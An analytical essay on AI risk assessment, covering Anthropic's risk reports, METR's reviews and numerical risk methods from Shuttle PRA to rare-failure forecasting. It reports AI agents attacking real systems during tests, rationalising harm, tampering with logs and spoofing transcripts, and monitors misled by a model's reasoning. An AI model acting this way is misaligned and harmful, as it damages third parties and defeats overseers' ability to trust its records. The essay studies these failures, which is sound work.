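The most important supporting claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because Anthropic repeatedly argues that a bad behaviour is probably rare because it has not seen it, which follows only if the models could not have hidden it. The company adds that a model would have to get many things right in a row to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not good enough to do so. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic admitted that this kind of evidence is less reassuring about harm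 from a single action than about long plans that a model must carry out reliably and in secret.

Four lines of evidence concern the models' aims. Earlier Claude models, trained in a similar way, showed no severe, pervasive misalignment. When researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, its bad behaviour was easy to spot. Anthropic also examined the current models' training for anything likely to produce hidden aims, and then tested the finished models. It became less sure of the evidence from the deliberately misaligned model after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, because nobody had deliberately trained those agents to misbehave.

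The safeguards argument is that a misaligned model would probably try to cause harm more than once, many of its attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, and staff would detect at least one and then fix the problem. This is plausible for damage that staff can reverse. It is weaker for a model that copies itself out of the company, since one success may be enough, and for a model that works less hard than it could, since that is inherently hard to detect. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the monitoring does not cover all use of agents and that the public version omits specific weaknesses.

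Anthropic also has to argue that eight pathways are enough. Its main support is that its staff thought carefully and found no others worth adding, so the argument has the same coverage problem as a red team's search.

### What "low" and "likely" mean

Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February and raised the rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, though it wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Because these ratings are ordinal, they show that Anthropic became more worried, but not whether it thinks the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

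Words like "likely" become harder to interpret when an argument combines several of them. Suppose each of the four steps in the safeguards argument is "likely", given the steps before it. If "likely" means 90%, all four hold about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If it means 70%, they all hold only 24% of the time. Each step has to hold just over 84% of the time for all four to hold more often than not. If a step doesn't hold, the model might still fail to cause a catastrophe, but for reasons other than the safeguards.

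The argument about the models' aims combines verbal estimates in the other direction, from weaker to stronger. Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" from the first and last of its four lines of evidence, "somewhat unlikely" from the middle two, and "very unlikely" from all four together. This is legitimate if the lines are independent. If each one cut the odds of misalignment to a third of their previous value, four independent lines would reduce even odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. But if all four amounted to the same observation, that Anthropic looked and saw nothing, the odds would fall only once, to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. The inferences from experience with earlier models and from tests of current ones both depend on Anthropic noticing severe misalignment if it were there, so they could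 easily be wrong together.

The report also contains a review by Claude. The review may have caught gaps in the reasoning, but it can't reassure anyone who worries that Claude is hiding something.

### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes examples that the public version leaves out, and assessed Anthropic's account of its evidence without gathering their own. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its feedback on the draft led to minor changes that did not alter METR's conclusions.

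METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. A model's aims matter little if it cannot carry out a long, secret plan, and evidence about those aims comes largely from tests and the model's own written reasoning, both of which a misaligned model might distort. Safeguards depend on staff noticing trouble, and the withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

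Capability limits are only a temporary basis for rating risk as low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied partly on them, and Anthropic has since built much stronger models. The limits are also getting harder to measure. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, which makes the company less sure of its rating for that risk too. An assessment that depends mainly on a model's weakness needs redoing with each new model and will eventually stop working.

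Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They could still agree that the risk was low for other reasons. Similarly, a doctor may think a patient probably has no tumour because tumours are rare at that age, even if the scan was too blurred to show one and so gives no reassurance.

METR also doubted whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the methods produce a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If the methods would also produce "low" 80% of the time when the risk is high, the rating reduces that 20% only to about 17%. If they would do so just 10% of the time, it falls to about 3%. A reader of the report can't tell which case applies.

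Anthropic already concedes much of this in its report. Among the limitations it lists are that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that capabilities or aims may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. So the disagreement is mostly about how much weight the alignment evidence deserves given these limitations.

Another reason to discount that evidence is that training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this among several lapses the company disclosed. If a model's score depends on its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable, and monitors that read the reasoning will then miss problems they should catch.

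### The cybersecurity tests

Events in the summer of 2026 provide a rare check on such judgements. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. In each case the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

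Anthropic at first explained the incidents as operational failures. The models had apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. In a letter to Congress, the company wrote that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed in October that the company could have handled the letter better. He was answering another critic, Nathan Calvin, not METR, and he defended Anthropic's overall record by listing safety decisions that had cost it money.

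By September Anthropic had changed its mind about the cause. It conceded that it had been too confident about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was Claude's own account of them. It had studied the first three incidents by re-running the models from points in the original records after editing the evidence they saw. Stronger hints that the target was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, the stronger hints should have been enough to stop it.

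The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the same evidence, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Mythos 5 could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but interpreted it differently when the correct conclusion would have meant giving up. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning". It calls the other main problem "recklessness", meaning that a model keeps pursuing its task even when doing so could cause harm.

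The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that it had permission. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it carried on with the attack in most of the re-runs, which shows that a single record of good behaviour can be luck.

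Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was misaligned and serious but narrow. Each model worked alone on its assigned task, and the company found no hidden goals, coordination with other agents or attempts at concealment. These findings fit its claim that catastrophic risk was low, at least for catastrophes that require secrecy.

They reflect less well on its testing. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It had seen milder cases, as when Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing in a business exercise after calling the practice unethical. But it had never run a cybersecurity test in which some signs pointed to a simulation and others to a real environment, and the task had no permitted solution. Earlier assessment had therefore identified the type of failure but missed how severe it could be, which is what matters for a claim about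 catastrophic risk.

The fourth incident raises the most doubt about the ratings. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and Anthropic did not know about it when it rated the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" in February. Nobody found the incident for about seven months, although a record of it existed throughout. The last steps of the safeguards argument require staff to notice at least one attempt and respond. The argument mostly covers everyday internal use, and this failure occurred in a test run, but in either setting a record offers no protection if nobody examines it.

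Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident as severe. The company also reported that one set of new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. If the same reasoning can mislead Claude as a reviewer, the search may also have missed some incidents. The live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught these behaviours in tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes other changes the company made to its monitoring and test environments after the incidents.

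In August, METR had faced the same difficulty of inferring motives from records when it investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that the agents wanted to steal a benchmark's solutions. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and examined records of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that agents also tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Messages between agents are still fairly good evidence of motive because they weren't written for a human examiner, but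 an investigator first has to establish which records are genuine.

### Access, redactions and independence

The public already knows more about Anthropic's risk reports because of outside reviewers. Without METR, readers would not have learned that the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse. Anthropic also found the records of the fourth incident while assembling material for METR's separate investigation of the cybersecurity tests.

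In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic revised the section, and METR wrote an updated review. By November METR had much more access, and it agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it added that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Such disagreement is useful because a company has an interest in deciding that it has not yet reached a threshold.

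METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on greater access, but it states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up its competitors, a legitimate concern, particularly for anyone who fears a race. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. But it also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic had removed nothing from the October review, but the reviewers had seen much less.

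On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The October review of the misalignment section, published five days later, still followed the earlier access terms.

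In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks, but those regulators do not need the bank's continuing consent.

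The objection about ties is a reason to want more reviewers, though METR's harsh criticism of the August report suggests that the ties have not made it timid. The objection about authority is harder to answer. METR can publish an unfavourable opinion, but nothing obliges Anthropic to act on it, and a reviewer who depends on the company for access has some reason to stay on good terms with it. The new arrangement removes the veto over risk analysis but leaves that dependence in place. A law giving evaluators a right of entry could end the dependence, though evaluators would still need enough people who understand the evidence.

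Access also does little about models that behave differently when they recognise a test. METR (2026) warned in March that such awareness might weaken Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6. The usual fear is that a model behaves better in a test than in real use. In the summer's incidents, models instead excused behaviour that harmed real organisations on the grounds that they were in a simulation. Awareness of testing can therefore make a test result look too good or too bad.

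This makes the apparent progress since Mythos 5 hard to judge. In a simulated copy of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Every time the newer models acted harmfully, they had first correctly stated that the environment was a simulation. If the target had been real, they might have refused, or they might have convinced themselves that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being evaluated. A tester could try to separate the two explanations by varying how real the same task looks and comparing the results, but a safe test can never put a real organisation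 at risk, and a capable model may work that out.

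## Numerical estimates of severe risk, from the Space Shuttle to AI misuse

Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models "low" without giving a probability. For years NASA assessed the Space Shuttle in much the same way. Engineers listed the ways each part could fail and ranked the failures by their worst effect, mostly without estimating how likely they were. In January 1986 Challenger broke apart on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board.

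### Why NASA distrusted numbers

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman records that the programme's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

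A safety officer had estimated the risk from the booster rockets by counting past failures. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people. They argued that the past success of crewed flights justified relying on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman pointed out that this argument also appealed to history, and that managers' and engineers' judgments of the risk differed by a factor of 1,000. He suggested that this might be because managers wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding.

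Feynman's own estimate for the main engines was rough, but somebody who disagrees with it can say which step is wrong. That is impossible with "engineering judgment". The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. Feynman guessed that at least one more surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this meant about one failure in 500 missions for each engine.

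NASA did use numbers when they were reassuring. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". But the seals weren't supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied between flights. Officials also had a formula for the erosion, about which Feynman wrote, "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" Some measurements were twice what the formula predicted.

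### Probabilistic risk assessment and the loss record

After the accident, a committee of the US National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, spent 14 months auditing NASA's methods. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the council found that NASA relied too much on qualitative assessments and recommended that it make more use of methods such as probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

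In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list the sequences of failures that could lead to a disaster, estimate the probability of each failure and combine them. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 flights. If they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 flights. But if both need the same power supply, which fails once in 1,000 flights, the crew loses both pumps about once in 900 flights, a risk analysts would miss if they rated each part separately.

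Nuclear regulators had adopted PRA a decade earlier. SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to do the same, describes this history in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. The first reactor study was intensely criticized when it came out in 1975, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with such events.

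NASA took longer to accept probabilistic methods. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) describe them as gaining acceptance there only in recent years, helped by cases that required them, such as the launch of the Galileo spacecraft with plutonium on board. By July 2005, after the loss of Columbia and another seven astronauts, NASA roughly estimated the risk at 1 in 100 per flight, the same figure its engineers had given Feynman. The New York Times (2005) reported that the estimate combined flight experience, computer simulations and expert judgement.

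The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and two flights ended in disaster. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The record therefore refutes the managers' estimate, but it doesn't establish that the engineers' estimate was exactly right, because two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any constant risk between about 1 in 560 and 1 in 19.

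The risk wasn't constant either. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA, near the end of the programme, used what it had learned in 30 years to reassess the risk of the early flights. The main finding, according to a news report on collectSPACE, was that the Shuttle had become ten times safer since its first flight in 1981. If the later risk was about 1 in 100, the first crew faced a risk of roughly 1 in 10. John Shannon, the programme manager, said that "there was no way to know at the time". A PRA includes only the failures that somebody has thought of, so its total is likely to be too low for a new machine. It can still help in deciding what to fix. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, describes the assessment's purpose as identifying what contributes to the risk and how much.

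### How far the comparison with AI holds

NASA's managers had schedules to keep, as AI companies do, and they took each successful flight as evidence that a known fault was acceptable. A company that has released several models without a catastrophe can easily reason the same way. The disagreement between NASA's managers and engineers about the Shuttle's risk became visible only because Feynman had numerical estimates from both, and they would have seemed to agree if everyone had answered "low".

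The technical side transfers less well to AI. NASA's analysts could test a turbine blade on its own, and they had data from thousands of rocket flights. Nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, and a new model replaces the old one after a few months. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, and criminals can study it to find ways to break it, problems that don't arise with a turbine blade. NASA could lose a Shuttle, investigate and fly again. The worst AI risks might not allow a second attempt, so the first estimate matters more, although it would be the least reliable.

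### Risk matrices

NASA kept using ratings after it adopted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). NASASpaceflight's *NASA balancing the risk matrix* (2006) describes a risk matrix the Shuttle programme was using that year, a grid with three levels of severity and four of likelihood. The top severity level, "catastrophic", covered any event at least as bad as one death or the loss of a major piece of equipment. In a risk matrix, the cell where a hazard's two ratings meet, often coloured green, amber or red, determines its priority. Many companies use this kind of matrix for AI.

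An open-ended top severity class is a serious problem for extreme risks. Suppose a matrix's highest severity class is "1,000 deaths or more" and its lowest likelihood class is "below 1%". A 0.9% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 0.9% chance of ten million deaths go in the same cell, although the expected deaths are 9 and 90,000. A 2% chance of 1,000 deaths gets a higher rating than either because it falls in a higher likelihood class, but its expected deaths are only 20.

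In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that the method itself produces such errors. A typical matrix correctly and unambiguously ranks only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. Companies that use the matrix's colours to allocate their safety budgets will therefore misdirect some of the money.

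Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than random guessing when the more severe hazards are also the less likely ones. Suppose a matrix has two levels per scale, divided at a 50% chance and at $50 million of damage. A hazard that is low on both scales is rated green, and one that is high on either is rated amber. A 10% chance of losing $65 million is therefore amber, and a 35% chance of losing $40 million is green. But the expected losses are $6.5 million and $14 million, so the matrix gives the lower rating to the hazard with more than twice the expected loss. Severe AI risks probably fit this pattern, since small failures happen daily and catastrophes have been rare or absent.

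Finer classes would help, and a company could easily add levels for a million deaths and for a hundred million, each ten or a hundred times the last. This would fix the problem in the ten-million-death example, but the likelihood ratings would still be vague and depend on who fills in the grid. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes replacing a direct guess at likelihood with 64 observable factors, such as whether anyone has tested the system for bias. A reviewer can check the answer for each factor, but Murphy and Matthews then add up the factors, so the total is another ordinal score, like Canada's.

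### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI tried to estimate harm in dollars. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of victim and a method. They range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to state agencies that spy on other governments. For each scenario the basic calculation is

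expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of getting through several stages, such as gaining entry and avoiding detection. Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The annual damage is $20 million. If AI raises each of the four factors by 30%, an increase that would not look alarming in any one of them, the damage rises to about $57 million, or 2.9 times as much.

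The researchers first estimated the factors for a world without useful AI, using published incident data that an expert then checked. To estimate the effect of AI, they used the benchmarks Cybench (40 security puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated each factor, assuming attackers had an AI that could solve the tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons and answered again.

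A computer simulation combined the answers. In each round it picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's range and multiplied the values. Many rounds produced a distribution of possible annual losses. For the ransomware scenario, the average was higher than at least three quarters of the results. This happens when a few results are enormous. For example, nine losses of $10 million and one of $1 billion average $109 million, which is not close to any of the ten. Someone who reads only the average, or only the middle of the range, will misunderstand the risk.

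The human study cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, which had both human and model estimates, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the difference in total risk could exceed a factor of ten. The human estimates may be wrong too, but a gap this large makes the size of the risk in the other eight scenarios very uncertain.

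In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, one of which was espionage by the most capable states. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to Claude's assessment that current tools would hinder a skilled attacker, and partly to an artefact of its estimates. Claude often gave narrower ranges than those for the world without AI, which cut off high values and lowered the average. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and SaferAI has not yet checked the models against real incidents.

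The scenarios also leave out some important reactions. In them, defenders don't adapt as attackers' AI improves, and profitable attacks don't draw in more criminals. A critic commenting on SaferAI's post argues that experts who estimate total damage directly would account for such effects and do better than a rigid formula. SaferAI replies that experts asked a broad question may each imagine a different scenario, so nobody can tell what they disagree about. It cites older research in favour of narrow questions but concedes that it has not compared the two approaches on AI. An obvious next step would be to ask the same experts both kinds of question, which SaferAI says it would like to do.

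In 2026 SaferAI was extending its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's wishes, it was following a "very different approach" that was more qualitative. SaferAI was founded on the case for quantifying risk, but it had not found a way to calculate this one.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

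Another line of research starts with the model's behaviour instead of the attacker's. Zero failures in a test give only a crude upper limit on the failure rate, as in the red-team calculations above. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test question. The researchers, mostly from Anthropic, estimate each question's probability of drawing a harmful answer and look at how the highest one grows as they add questions. Over large samples it tends to follow the rule

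−log *p* = *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *p* is the highest probability among *n* questions, and *c* and *k* are constants that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest questions in the test.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions draws a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The left side of the formula has fallen by a third. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of questions, the riskiest of 100,000 will draw a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, and the riskiest of a million about once in 15. The developer can forecast this without seeing a harmful answer in ordinary testing.

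Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over all their test sizes this fell to 72%, and the average error was about a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low, the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases. This is accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble, but not to show that a model is safe by a narrow margin. The researchers checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the number of questions they had tested, and a popular service handles billions. They also assumed that the public asks the same kinds of questions as the testers, whereas attackers change their questions when they fail.

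In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate such small probabilities with less computing than before. They alter a copy of the model so that it often gives harmful answers, then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose 200 of the copy's 500 answers are harmful, and each was 4,000 times less likely to come from the original. The original's estimated failure rate is then (200/500) × (1/4,000), or 1 in 10,000. Estimating this rate equally well by counting the original's failures would take tens of thousands of answers.

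They also measured the effect of repeated tries. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely reply. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had given a harmful answer to 74% of them at least once.

OpenAI has tested forecasts of model misbehaviour against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They used the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies to forecast the rates in real conversations after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time.

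The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI had predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers can probably fix. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. They did better than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

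This method has an advantage over most safety tests because its conversations give the model few signs that it is being tested. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real ones. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. But the method is unlikely to find very rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several newer attempts at the problem and notes that severe behaviours may be too rare to sample directly.

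Better statistics won't help if the test lacks the kind of input that causes the failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that such a gap biases risk forecasts downwards. If a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no method that uses only common inputs can predict how the model will behave on rare ones. The paper proposes training models so that their failures are easier to forecast. This is sensible, but it would not reveal a kind of input that nobody had considered.

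### Whether a poor number is better than none

OpenAI's error also shows why numerical estimates are useful. Its researchers stated a rate before looking at the results, so anyone can see that they were wrong by a factor of 21, and the researchers could look for the cause. If they had predicted only that the behaviour would be "rare", they could have claimed to be right, since 35 cases in 100,000 is still rare.

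*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, a 2022 IBM paper by Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, points out that a standard metric makes it possible to compare all the systems it measures, while a qualitative review is broader and can find problems that a fixed set of tests would miss. The paper also counts more than 70 metrics for fairness alone, so a company can still choose one that makes its system look good.

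The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. SaferAI argues for quantitative thresholds because, in its view, companies can easily reinterpret verbal ones when they become inconvenient. But NASA did the same with a numerical rule for certifying Shuttle engines, which originally required two sample engines to run for twice as long as the period being certified. After turbine blades cracked at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, with no margin. Because the limits were numerical, Feynman could still reconstruct the change afterwards.

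False precision is a danger, and it grows when experts share a mistake. Suppose each of the four factors in SaferAI's formula could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is uncertain by about a factor of four. If the experts overestimate every factor for the same reason, the result is 16 times too high. SaferAI's simulation uses one expert's answers at a time, which allows for an expert who is pessimistic about everything, but it cannot correct an error that all nine experts share. Shared errors do occur in practice. Most of the virologists who predicted the results of the Cambridge laboratory trial were wrong in the same direction.

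Missing scenarios are worse because they don't widen the range. SaferAI covers nine kinds of attack and says that entirely new ones would need a different method. A total for those nine therefore leaves out any damage AI could do through other kinds of cyberattack, and a company that treats it as complete would repeat the mistake of the early Shuttle estimates. The numbers are safer to use for narrower questions, such as which stage of an attack AI makes easier, or whether a new model misbehaves more than the last.

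The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories that develop the most capable models to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect society as a whole. The company can choose whether the estimate is quantitative, qualitative or something in between. It could be a single rating such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, or a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. A company could therefore use euros for cyberattacks, which have a record of losses, and a single word for loss of control. This may fairly reflect what anyone can currently calculate, but a regulator could not tell from the single word whether the company expected 9 deaths or 90,000.
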